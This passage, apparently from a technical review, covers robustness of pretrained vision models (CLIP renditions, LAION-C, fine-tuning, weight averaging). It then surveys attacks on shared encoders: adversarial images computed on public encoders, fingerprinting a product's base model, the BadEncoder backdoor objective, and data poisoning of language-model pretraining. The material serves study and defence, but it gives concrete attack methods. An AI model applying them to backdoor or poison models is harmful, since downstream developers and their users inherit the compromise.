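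Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged a limit to their deletion, which had seemed to answer the objection. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of other animals. The model could still learn what sketches look like in general and combine that with what it knew about dogs from photographs.

The following year, several of the same researchers removed the whole style (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They first checked the earlier training set and found that at least about 11 million renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures) had survived the deletion. They then labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions. They kept only the images that the classifiers sorted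 with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind.

A CLIP model trained only on the 57 million photographs scored 17.8% on the cleaned rendition tests. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 39.7% to 39.0%. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so a larger collection of photographs did not close the gap. Extending the result to billions of images is an extrapolation, though the stable ratio gives it some support.

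The 2024 experiment challenges the 2023 experiment's conclusion, although the measurements are compatible. A model can do without training sketches that closely resemble the test images, but it does much worse if it has seen no sketches at all. For renditions, most of the apparent ability to handle a new style came from having seen that style in training.

The result was different for new kinds of photograph. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so broad training kept its advantage even without sketches. Coverage may still explain this, since LAION's photographs presumably include many odd angles and cluttered backgrounds, and these remained in the training data.

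A company that sorts pictures from the web has little reason to care whether its model generalises to sketches or has seen millions of them in training. But a hospital with a new type of scanner cannot assume that the training data included similar images, so CLIP's high scores on sketches give it little assurance.

### Distortions made to be rare on the web

One way to test models on unfamiliar conditions is to invent images that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of such images to replace ImageNet-C, an older set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts. These flaws are common in web images, and Li and colleagues easily found examples in LAION, so the older benchmark may no longer test models on unfamiliar conditions. Recent models also score so highly on ImageNet-C that it hardly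 distinguishes between them.

LAION-C uses six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another reduces it to bent vertical lines. Two more cover it, one with stickers and the other with geometric shapes. Of the last two, one shifts strips of the photograph sideways with altered colours, and the other brightens and darkens alternate squares. The task is to assign each image to one of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair.

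Li and colleagues give several reasons to think that these images are less familiar to web-trained models. On a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, based on CLIP features, LAION is about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. Models also did worse on LAION-C, but that alone is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can make an image hard by hiding the object. To check that enough of the object remained, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained model on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the images contained plenty of information that the model could not use before fine-tuning.

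They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for two and a half seconds. The best model clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and altered brightness. The two were about level on the other distortions, except that people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had outperformed models by a wide margin on distorted images. But the new comparison uses the best of 58 models for each distortion, and people still did better than most models on mosaics and shifted strips. The models and the people also tended to fail on different images, so equal accuracy does not mean they recognise objects in the same way. The benchmark was also hard for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that have since had several successors.

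Li and colleagues take the results as a sign that the best models really have become better at handling the unexpected, a more optimistic conclusion than the one about renditions. Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. The rendition study trained fairly small models from scratch on at most 57 million images, whereas LAION-C tested existing models, some much larger. A distorted photograph also keeps fragments of real texture and colour that a line drawing lacks. Since Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes does little to predict robustness to natural ones, a high score on LAION-C would be weak evidence that a model will work in a new hospital.

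### What fine-tuning can lose

Most developers adapt a pretrained model before using it, so it matters whether the gain remains after adaptation. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear classifier on frozen features. Across ten pairs of ordinary and shifted data, fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on the ordinary data (85% against 83%) but lower average accuracy on the shifted data (59% against 66%).

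Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features unevenly, which they prove for a class of linear models. An invented example shows the mechanism. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced a single feature, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and a final layer multiplies it by a number v. In all the examples available for adaptation, x₂ happens to be 0.

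If the developer freezes the feature and trains only v, training sets v to 2. The model then computes x₁ + x₂, which is correct for every input, including the kind missing from the adaptation data.

In full fine-tuning, v and the weights inside the feature change together. Suppose v and both weights start at 0.5. With small training steps, v and the weight on x₁ both rise to 1, at which point the model gets every training example right. The weight on x₂ stays at 0.5 because x₂ is always 0 in training, so its weight doesn't affect the loss. The model now computes x₁ + 0.5x₂. It gives the correct answer, 1, for the input (1, 0), but gives 1.5 instead of 2 for (1, 1). The pretrained feature correctly gave the two numbers equal weight, and fine-tuning made the weights unequal by changing only the one on x₁.

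The example also suggests a remedy, which is to train v alone before fine-tuning everything. Then v starts at 2, the training error is already zero, and nothing has to change. In real networks the error is not zero after this first step, but fine-tuning should still change the features less. When Kumar and colleagues trained a linear classifier first and fine-tuned afterwards, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy was 1 point higher on ordinary data and 10 points higher on shifted data. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early did not give the same benefit. When the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, it did not match the linear classifier on shifted data at any stage of training. With poorer features or a small shift, full fine-tuning could work better.

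Distorted features cannot be the whole story. When CLIP's developers adapted it to ImageNet, they left the encoder frozen, so the features could not have changed, yet the model lost most of its effective robustness. The new classifier must have used the same features in a way that suited ImageNet better than other images. Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a linear classifier, which in CLIP's case had already given up part of the zero-shot model's advantage. (Whether resistance to deliberate changes survives fine-tuning is a separate matter.)

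### Averaging the model before and after

Wortsman and colleagues found a simpler way to keep more of the advantage. They fine-tuned the model as usual and then averaged each of its parameters with the value that the parameter had before fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, the new model has the parameters

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

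where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 would end at 0.4. The result is a single model of the same size, so it costs no more to run.

It is surprising that this works, because a network's output does not depend linearly on its parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks usually produces one that does no better than an untrained network. The method seems to succeed because the fine-tuned model began as the zero-shot model and has not moved too far from it. Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy stays high all along the straight path between the two sets of parameters, but they did not establish exactly why. When only a linear classifier has changed, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, so the puzzle does not arise.

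On the five shifted sets in the table above, the averaged models were 4 to 6 points more accurate than those from earlier work, while accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. They were also 1 to 9 points more accurate than the zero-shot models on shifted data, so averaging more than recovered the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Six further tests included satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places. In these, averaging with α = 0.5 improved accuracy on shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on unshifted data fell by at most 0.3 points.

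The method also makes accuracy on shifted data less sensitive to the settings of fine-tuning, such as the size of the training steps. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes to these settings could greatly alter that accuracy. A developer could not detect this from accuracy on the ordinary data, which is often the only kind available. A fixed α of 0.5 came close to the best result in most of their experiments, so a developer without shifted data can still use the method. But averaging requires access to both sets of parameters, which customers who fine-tune a model through a provider's online service may not have.

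### Language models

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers. When CLIP appeared, the few comparable studies of language models had mixed results. Pretraining had improved accuracy on shifted data when models classified the sentiment of a text, but models that answered questions about a passage showed little effective robustness.

Parameter averaging has since spread to language models, though for another purpose. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies it to models trained on worked solutions. As this training continues, a model's first answer is more often right, but its answers become less varied, which matters when a user can let it try a problem many times. Averaging an early version of the model with a later one is meant to keep both the variety and the accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the averaged model was more likely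 to reach a correct answer within a given number of attempts. As in image models, further training improves the measured skill at the expense of another, and averaging helps recover what was lost. But the tests did not compare ordinary with shifted data, so they do not show whether averaging makes a language model more robust to distribution shift.

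## Can a public pretrained model be used to attack the models built on it?

Anyone can download a public encoder, including people who want to attack the systems built on it. Experiments since 2018 show that images prepared using a public encoder can fool private models that use it. The attack works best when the developer has left the encoder unchanged, and thorough fine-tuning can make it almost useless.

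### An attacker who holds part of the target

Suppose an online marketplace wants to block photographs of banned goods. It trains a small classifier on features from CLIP's image encoder and keeps the classifier private. An attacker knows or guesses that the marketplace uses this encoder and downloads the same one. The attacker cannot see the classifier or its training data, and cannot test images on it.

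The target computes g(f(x)), where f is the public encoder and g is the private classifier. The attacker knows everything about f and nothing about g, whereas older threat models assume either full access to the target or none. Because f is often a large network and g a single layer, the attacker can know most of the target.

The attacker also avoids querying the target model, which was the most conspicuous part of earlier attacks. Papernot and colleagues had to query the hosted classifiers they attacked, and a provider can notice, limit or charge for queries. An attacker who works only on f sends the provider nothing until the image is finished.

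The computation uses only f, so an attacker can do it before g exists. An image prepared today might fool a filter that someone trains next year, if the developer leaves f mostly unchanged. The same image might also fool a dozen other systems built on f. Researchers can therefore measure how far Bommasani and colleagues' worry about a single point of failure is justified.

### Imitating another image's features

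Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, carried out an early and extensive test of this idea. Their attacker starts with two images, a source s and a target t, and wants the private model to give an altered version of s the label it gives t. Let f_K(x) be the output of the public model's K-th layer. The attacker looks for an altered image s' that

minimises the distance between f_K(s') and f_K(t), while the visible difference between s' and s stays within a budget.

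If the developer copied the first K layers without changing them, and the two sets of features matched exactly, the private model would give s' and t the same label. Its later layers receive only the output of layer K, so their training makes no difference. In practice, the attacker can't match the features exactly within the budget, and gets them as close as possible. Wang and colleagues set the budget using a measure of distortion that compares patterns of brightness among neighbouring pixels, because they found that it left less noticeable marks than a simple distance between pixel values.

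They built four private models, choosing for each the method of adaptation that gave the highest accuracy. The face recogniser, for example, used a public model that had learned to recognise 2,622 people. Wang and colleagues retrained only its last layer, to recognise 65 different people, and reached an accuracy of 98.55%. They then attacked images that the private models had classified correctly:

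| Task | Layers copied and frozen | Attack produced the chosen label (%) | Attack produced any wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.35 |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1 | 37.25 |

The success rate for the attacker's chosen label is better evidence that the shared layers caused the failure than the success rate for any wrong label. The iris recogniser was so sensitive to noise that the attack produced a wrong label almost every time, whichever layer the attacker imitated. But random noise is unlikely to make the recogniser mistake one person for a particular other person, and the attack's success rate at doing so fell below 40% when the attacker imitated layer 10 or lower.

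Wang and colleagues found that a simpler attack failed. They used a leading method to alter images so that the public model misclassified them, then tried the same images on the private models. Fewer than 0.3% worked. The private models had new final layers and different categories, so an image just across the boundary between two of the public model's categories was not especially likely to cross a boundary in theirs. *Smart App Attack* (2022), a study of models inside Android apps, also found that images computed from a pretrained model's decision boundary did poorly on models adapted from it, and gave the same explanation. An attacker has to target the features that the two models share.

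Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on classifiers they built themselves using the tutorials that three machine learning platforms gave their customers. For ethical reasons, they did not attack any real customer's model. The attack produced the chosen label 96.5% of the time on a flower classifier built with Google's tutorial, 99.4% on one built with Microsoft's toolkit, and 88.0% on a classifier of ants and bees built with PyTorch, Facebook's software library. In all three cases, they trained only a new final layer. This was the default in Google's tutorial, but Microsoft's tutorial recommended fine-tuning the whole model.

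### One pattern for every image

The 2018 attack still required some knowledge of the target. The attacker needed a picture from the class to imitate, and did best when aiming at the deepest frozen layer. A later paper, *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, assumed an attacker who knows only the public pretrained model. *Headless Horseman* (2020) introduced an attack that needed no information about the target's labels and lowered the accuracy of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 by more than 40%.

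In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) looked for a single pattern that an attacker could add to any image. The attacker computes this pattern from the pretrained model before any developer fine-tunes it, without knowing the eventual task.

They compared the parameters of pretrained models before and after fine-tuning and found that the first layers changed least. Those layers respond to edges and textures, which are useful for almost any collection of photographs. The attack therefore searches for a small pattern that makes the first layer's average output over many pretraining images as large as possible. Adding the pattern to random noise of varying brightness and contrast during the search helps it work on images unlike those used in pretraining.

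Ban and Dong fine-tuned each pretrained model on ten classification tasks, including breeds of pet, types of car and dishes of food. With the pattern added, the average error rate for a network called ResNet-101 was 72.2%, compared with 59.3% for the best earlier method tested. For the smaller ResNet-50, it was 77.8%, compared with 69.3%. For a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into square patches, it was 95.3%, compared with 77.7%.

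These figures are error rates over the whole test set, so they include images that the models would have got wrong without the attack. For ResNet-101, the error rate ranged from 11.4% to 95.0% across the ten tasks, and ordinary mistakes may account for much of the error at the low end. The attack could change each pixel value by up to ε = 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness steps, compared with the usual limit of 8.

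Ban and Dong had the most success with the first layer, whereas Wang and colleagues had failed with early layers. On faces, Wang and colleagues' success rate fell to 1.2% when they imitated the features of layer 10 or lower. They were trying to make one image's features resemble another's, which takes more change at the level of edges and textures than the budget allows. Ban and Dong only wanted to disrupt the features. The best layer may also depend on how the model learned. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) suggests that vision transformers pretrained with labels are most vulnerable in their middle and deep layers, whereas more recent ones pretrained without labels are most vulnerable in their early layers. It also found that the features of pretrained models and their fine-tuned versions were more similar on adversarial images than on clean ones, so the disturbance survived fine-tuning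 at least as well as the ordinary features did.

### Turning CLIP's features away

These experiments covered only classification, but developers also use CLIP's encoder in systems that outline objects, write captions and answer questions. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether images prepared on CLIP alone could disrupt all of these. The attacker cannot query the target or see its parameters, and does not need the correct answers or a model for the target's task.

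A vision transformer computes a list of features for each patch of the image at every layer. The attack compares the features of each patch before and after the change by their cosine similarity. For two lists of features a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If a patch has the features (3, 4), changing them to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 1, because only the length has changed. Changing them to (4, −3) reduces it to 0.

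Hu and colleagues chose this measure because CLIP's training matches images to texts by the direction of their features. The attack looks for a change d that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum over all layers l and all patches p of cos(f_l,p(x), f_l,p(x + d)), with |dᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i.

Like the attack of Mądry and colleagues, it takes many small steps, 250 in this case. The attacker doesn't know which part of the picture or which layer a downstream system relies on, so the attack disturbs them all. On one segmentation model, attacking every layer reduced the score from 46.2 to 4.2, while attacking only the last layer reduced it to 11.2.

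Hu and colleagues tried the altered images on more than 20 downstream models. Eleven families of these performed segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category, such as dog or grass. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Suppose the dog in a picture covers 120 pixels, and a model marks 100 pixels as dog, 80 of them correctly. The intersection is those 80 pixels, and the union is the 140 pixels that are in either region, so the score for dog is 80/140, or 57%. The mIoU is the average of this score over all categories. Both missed and wrongly marked pixels lower it.

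SAN, a segmentation model that uses one of the smaller CLIP encoders, scored 54.07 mIoU on clean images and 6.13 on the altered ones. Hu and colleagues also attacked SAN with full access, by raising its own training loss within the same budget, which reduced its score to 7.12. The attack made without access to SAN therefore did slightly more damage, though a better full-access attack might exist. When they computed the same kind of full-access attack on another segmentation model built on CLIP and tested it on SAN, SAN still scored 35.00. The public encoder was a much better surrogate for SAN than the other downstream model, at least with these methods.

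The best attack cut the average score of six object detectors to 29% of its clean value for categories they had seen in training and to 14% for new categories named in words. Hu and colleagues expected this difference, because a detector depends more on CLIP's knowledge for objects that its own training never covered. Several systems also made the same kind of mistake on the same picture, and in one example most of them reported a person who was not there.

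The damage was smaller when the task was answering questions about pictures. Accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6% for LLaVA, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model, and from 31.9% to 20.8% for OpenFlamingo, a similar model.

### How much of the damage is inherited?

LLaVA's encoder was larger than either of the encoders that Hu and colleagues used to prepare the attacks, so the attacker did not have an exact copy of any part of LLaVA. Many of their other targets had mismatched encoders too. A surrogate of a different design reduced the score of one segmentation model, ZSSeg, from 46.92 to 6.31, slightly lower than the 8.26 reached with a surrogate of the same design. But the mismatch often weakened the attack. SAN still scored 30.81 when the surrogate was a large convolutional network, an older kind of image model, instead of a transformer.

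Attacks that cross designs in this way weaken the simple account in which an attacker exploits a copied component. They fit a broader account in which encoders trained in the same way come to rely on similar features. Hu and colleagues tested the broader account by replacing their CLIP surrogate with an encoder of identical design that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. On a second segmentation test, the targets had these scores:

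| Target and its encoder | Clean images | Attack from CLIP encoder | Attack from classification encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg, small transformer | 46.2 | 4.2 | 24.4 |
| CAT-Seg, large transformer | 50.4 | 22.4 | 36.9 |
| SED, convolutional | 46.2 | 11.6 | 25.5 |
| FC-CLIP, convolutional | 54.9 | 13.3 | 33.6 |

The classification encoder was a much weaker surrogate than the CLIP encoder, but it still lowered the score by 21.7 points in the first row. The CLIP encoder lowered it by 20.2 points more than that. In all four rows, the classification encoder, which has no connection to CLIP, did about half as much damage as the CLIP encoder or somewhat more. Only the difference between the two can count as evidence that the target's vulnerability came from CLIP.

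Even the remainder may not be entirely due to inheritance. The two surrogates differed in both training data and training objective, and the CLIP encoder might be a better surrogate against any image model. Hu and colleagues had no unrelated targets for comparison, because every target contained some version of CLIP.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They computed attacks on each of 18 pretrained encoders from several families and tried them against systems built on the others. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was more likely between encoders of different sizes trained by the same method, but even then it often failed. This supports the idea that the relationship between surrogate and target matters, although a shared training method may not be enough for an attack to transfer.

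Differences between the attacks probably explain part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues, who randomly rescaled the image while computing the change, which makes the result depend less on a particular resolution. Without this rescaling, their attack using the convolutional CLIP surrogate reduced the first CAT-Seg model's score only to 40.8, instead of 23.3. Pulfer and colleagues used 50 steps where Hu and colleagues used 250, and acknowledge that resizing or flipping an image can defeat their attack.

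Among language models, inputs found on a base model likewise work better on its fine-tuned versions than inputs found on unrelated models.

### Robust to editing, not secure against attack

Pulfer and colleagues distinguish robustness from security, which people often confuse. They call a system robust if it keeps working after ordinary changes such as compression, blurring or rotation, and secure if it keeps working after changes designed to make it fail.

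Their example is DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without labels. They froze a small version of it and trained one final part for classification and another for segmentation. On clean images, the systems scored 96.3% accuracy in classification and 81.4 mIoU in segmentation. Heavy JPEG compression lowered these scores only to 95.8% and 81.2, while turning the images upside down lowered them to 87.9% and 61.0. Attacks designed for each task changed the images too little for people to notice, but reduced the scores to 0% and 11.8. A developer who tested only for compression, blur and changes of colour would have concluded that the systems were reliable.

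These attacks required knowledge of the final part. Pulfer and colleagues then tried an attack that used only the encoder and, as in the work on CLIP, lowered the cosine similarity between the features of clean and altered images. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.1% and the segmentation model's mIoU to 11.6. By comparison, an attack designed only for segmentation left the classifier 40.6% accurate. Not knowing the task therefore weakened the attack very little, and the altered images worked against both systems.

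The damage extended to other uses of frozen encoders. In a search for pictures of the same building, the small DINOv2's score fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easiest set of queries. PaliGemma, which combines an image encoder with a separate language model, captioned an altered picture of a dog leaping for a frisbee as a toy with a bin in the background. The attacker needed to run only the encoder, which is much smaller than the language model and so takes less compute.

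### How far fine-tuning moves the target

Most of the severe failures above involved an encoder that the developer had frozen or changed only slightly. Pulfer and colleagues tested the alternative by adapting three encoders to ImageNet in different ways and attacking each result with images computed on the original encoder. One method was LoRA, a popular and inexpensive form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small additions to some of the layers. The table shows accuracy under attack on ten easily distinguished categories:

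| Pretrained encoder | Frozen (%) | LoRA (%) | Fully fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA gave little protection, but full fine-tuning blocked most of the attack. By contrast, Ban and Dong reported an error rate of 95.3% for a fine-tuned model that had also started from MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Their attack allowed larger changes and targeted the first layer, which fine-tuning alters least, whereas Pulfer and colleagues disturbed the encoder's final features. Many of Ban and Dong's tasks also required fine distinctions, such as telling apart types of car, which a small disturbance can upset more easily. Measuring how much each difference contributed would require testing both attacks on the same fine-tuned models.

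Full fine-tuning can change a model's parameters by very different amounts. In the 2018 experiments, the flower model in the table had changed in every layer, and the attack produced the chosen label only 1.1% of the time. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer by following the PyTorch tutorial, the attack still worked 87.4% of the time. The tutorial used small training steps and stopped after 25 passes through the data, so the parameters probably changed very little. A developer therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning every parameter makes a model safe.

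*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) concluded that the most effective prevention would be to make the encoder considerably different from the public one. Wang and colleagues had already tried this by retraining their face recogniser with an added requirement that its features differ from the public model's by at least a set amount. The attack's success rate for a chosen label fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, but the attack still produced some wrong label 91.45% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 98.55% to 95.69%, and retraining took two hours instead of a few minutes.

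Many developers cannot change the encoder much, because they adapt a pretrained model precisely when they have little data. With 50 photographs of each person instead of 90, Wang and colleagues' face recogniser was still 97.69% accurate if they trained only the last layer. Retraining just two more layers reduced its accuracy to 19.1%. The developers with the least data are therefore likely to have the most exposed models. (Building the defence into the public encoder would avoid this problem, if the defence survived adaptation.)

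### What the experiments leave out

The effect on question answering may be smaller because a model can often guess an answer from the wording of the question, so it depends less on the picture. If someone asks what colour the banana is, "yellow" is a good guess even without the picture. Hu and colleagues offer this explanation and add that their attack ignores the text. The results for PaliGemma are consistent with this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right about half the time, but from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with more varied answers. The attack on PaliGemma was computed on the model's own encoder, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

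Another gap is that neither study attacked a working commercial service. Hu and colleagues attacked published research models, and Pulfer and colleagues built most of their targets by training small final parts on standard datasets. A company's system may crop, compress or resize an image before the encoder receives it, combine several models, or send doubtful cases to a person. Rescaling during the attack helps it withstand some of this processing. The results establish that the models have the weakness, but are weaker evidence of how often an attacker could exploit it in a complete product.

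Most of the later attacks also aim for any wrong output, which would be enough to stop a marketplace's filter from recognising a banned product. Making a face recogniser accept an intruder as a particular employee would require a specific wrong output, which proved much harder to produce once the developer had changed the shared layers.

### Would it help to hide the base model?

Hiding which encoder a product uses may not prevent these attacks, because an attacker may have only a few candidates to guess from. Wang and colleagues observed that each of the platforms they studied offered only a small number of pretrained models, and they devised a way to identify the one in use with a few queries.

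For each candidate encoder, Wang and colleagues prepared an image that makes all its final features close to zero. If the target's classifier sits directly on that encoder, its scores then depend only on the constants in its last layer, which are nearly equal for every class. If the target uses another encoder, the image produces ordinary features and the scores are very uneven. They measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1. Over seven private models, it was at most 0.058 for the right encoder and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The method could also tell apart two releases of the same Google model. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) later studied this kind of identification as an attack in itself.

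Hiding which pretrained model a service was built on can still help against an attacker who cannot query the service. It also helps if the service returns only its top answer, because this version of the test needs the scores for every class. The test failed on models whose developers had retrained more than the last layer. After Wang and colleagues retrained the face and iris recognisers to have different features, the test could no longer identify their origin.

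An attacker who guesses the wrong encoder may still succeed. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that one CLIP encoder can serve as a surrogate for a system built on another, so guessing that a product uses some version of CLIP may be enough. The attacker could also compute a change that disturbs several candidate encoders at once. Wang and colleagues raised a similar possibility when they proposed combining models built on different encoders as a defence, citing earlier work in which an attacker with full access defeated such a combination.

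Hiding the encoder's identity does not remove the weakness, and it withholds information that customers and outside testers need. If researchers discover a flaw in a public encoder, customers who do not know what their product contains cannot tell whether the flaw affects them, and testers cannot check for known attacks. Keeping the encoder's parameters private would protect more than hiding its name, but it would prevent developers from running or adapting the encoder on their own computers. Wang and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might still get a copy by posing as a customer if the provider gives customers the model itself.

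## Can a defect planted upstream reach the models built on top?

Researchers have planted backdoors in pretrained encoders and in the pretraining data of language models, and the backdoors still worked in models later built on the compromised ones with clean data. In these attacks the attacker creates the weakness, whereas the attacks in the previous section exploited one that ordinary encoders already have. The attacker can tamper with a model before developers download it, or put text or images on the web in the hope that someone will use them for pretraining.

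*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider can poison only a small share of the training data without alerting the model's builder, whereas a dishonest builder can poison all of it. Most earlier studies of backdoor defences used poisoned shares of 5% or less, so their results are weak evidence of how well those defences work on a model from a dishonest builder.

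### Tampering with a released encoder

In BadNets, the attacker trained a classifier to give a particular label whenever the trigger appeared. An encoder has no labels, and the attacker may never see the classifier that a developer trains on its features. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) solved this problem with a reference picture. Suppose the attacker wants every picture with a white square in the corner to be classified as a truck. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a truck and adjusts the encoder until it gives any picture with the square nearly the same features as that photograph. A developer who later trains a classifier on the encoder's features to recognise trucks will unknowingly also train it to label pictures with the square as trucks.

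Let f be the clean encoder and f' the altered one. Let x be an ordinary picture, x* the same picture with the trigger, and r the reference picture. If s measures how similar two sets of features are, the attack makes the average of this total as large as possible:

s(f'(x*), f'(r)) + λ₁ s(f'(r), f(r)) + λ₂ s(f'(x), f(x)).

The first term pulls the features of pictures with the trigger towards those of the reference picture. The second keeps the reference picture's features unchanged, so that a classifier will still recognise it as a truck. The third does the same for ordinary pictures, which keeps the encoder useful and the attack hidden. The weights on the last two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, were both 1 in the main experiments.

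Jia and colleagues pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-10 without using its labels, planted a backdoor in it, and trained a small classifier on its features for STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. When the backdoor's trigger was added to the test pictures, the classifier labelled 99.73% of them as trucks. A classifier built the same way on the clean encoder did so for 10.38% of them, close to the 10% expected with ten classes. This difference leaves little doubt that the backdoor came from the encoder. On ordinary pictures, the classifier was 76.18% accurate with the altered encoder and 76.14% with the clean one, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

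All three terms were necessary. The attack's success rate fell to 9.48% without the first and to 59.15% without the second. Removing the third reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 50.08% and also made the attack fail, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

The attacker did not need the original pretraining data. When Jia and colleagues altered the encoder using photographs of food instead, the attack still succeeded 98.15% of the time on STL10 and 84.80% on photographs of house numbers. The choice of reference picture mattered much more. One photograph of a truck gave a success rate of 99.73%, but two others gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three gave 99.24%, since the attack works if the eventual classifier recognises at least one of them.

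The attack also had high success rates on CLIP's encoder and on one that Google had released. In these experiments, the developer extracted features from the encoder without changing it. Shared encoders were also most vulnerable to altered images when used this way. Thorough fine-tuning would be a harder test of the attack.

Researchers have also tampered with pretrained language models. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 attack that needed no training data and changed only the lists of numbers the model uses to represent individual words.

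### Can a developer find or remove the backdoor?

Jia and colleagues tried three existing defences against their attack. Neural Cleanse and MNTD are meant to detect backdoors in classifiers, but neither detected the ones inherited from the encoder. A version of MNTD adapted to inspect encoders directly had low accuracy. PatchGuard offers a mathematical guarantee that a small patch on a picture cannot change the label, but its guarantees were too weak to be of much use against this attack.

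Han and colleagues tried to clean the encoder by distillation. The suspect encoder serves as the teacher, and a student learns to reproduce its features on a small set of clean pictures. Since those pictures never contain the trigger, the student never sees how the teacher responds to it. (A student can still pick up some traits from a teacher's outputs on unrelated data.)

A student that starts as a copy of the suspect encoder is accurate but also has the backdoor. Starting from random parameters leaves the backdoor out at first, but the student then loses a lot of accuracy because it has learned nothing from pretraining. Han and colleagues got the best results by first training the student on the clean pictures alone. They also fine-tuned the teacher on clean data before distillation to weaken its backdoor.

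Distillation reduced the attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51% and lowered accuracy by 6.35% in tests with two attacks, including BadEncoder, and four image datasets. A backdoor that works on more than a quarter of attempts is still serious for a traffic-sign reader or a face recogniser. The defence also requires clean data and additional training, which many people download a pretrained encoder to avoid. A developer who can get the encoder from a trusted source and verify that the copy is genuine avoids the problem with less effort.

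### Putting poison on the web

Trusting the provider does not help if the provider unknowingly trained on poisoned data from the web. In 2023, Carlini and others argued that an outsider could realistically plant such data. They estimated that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. For image models, Han and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which 300 poisoned images among three million were enough to create a backdoor.

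Most earlier studies of language models measured an attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. If attackers must poison a fixed percentage, larger models are better protected because they train on more text. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which would be a lot for an outsider to plant. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers need to plant more text as the training dataset grows.

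The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computing efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

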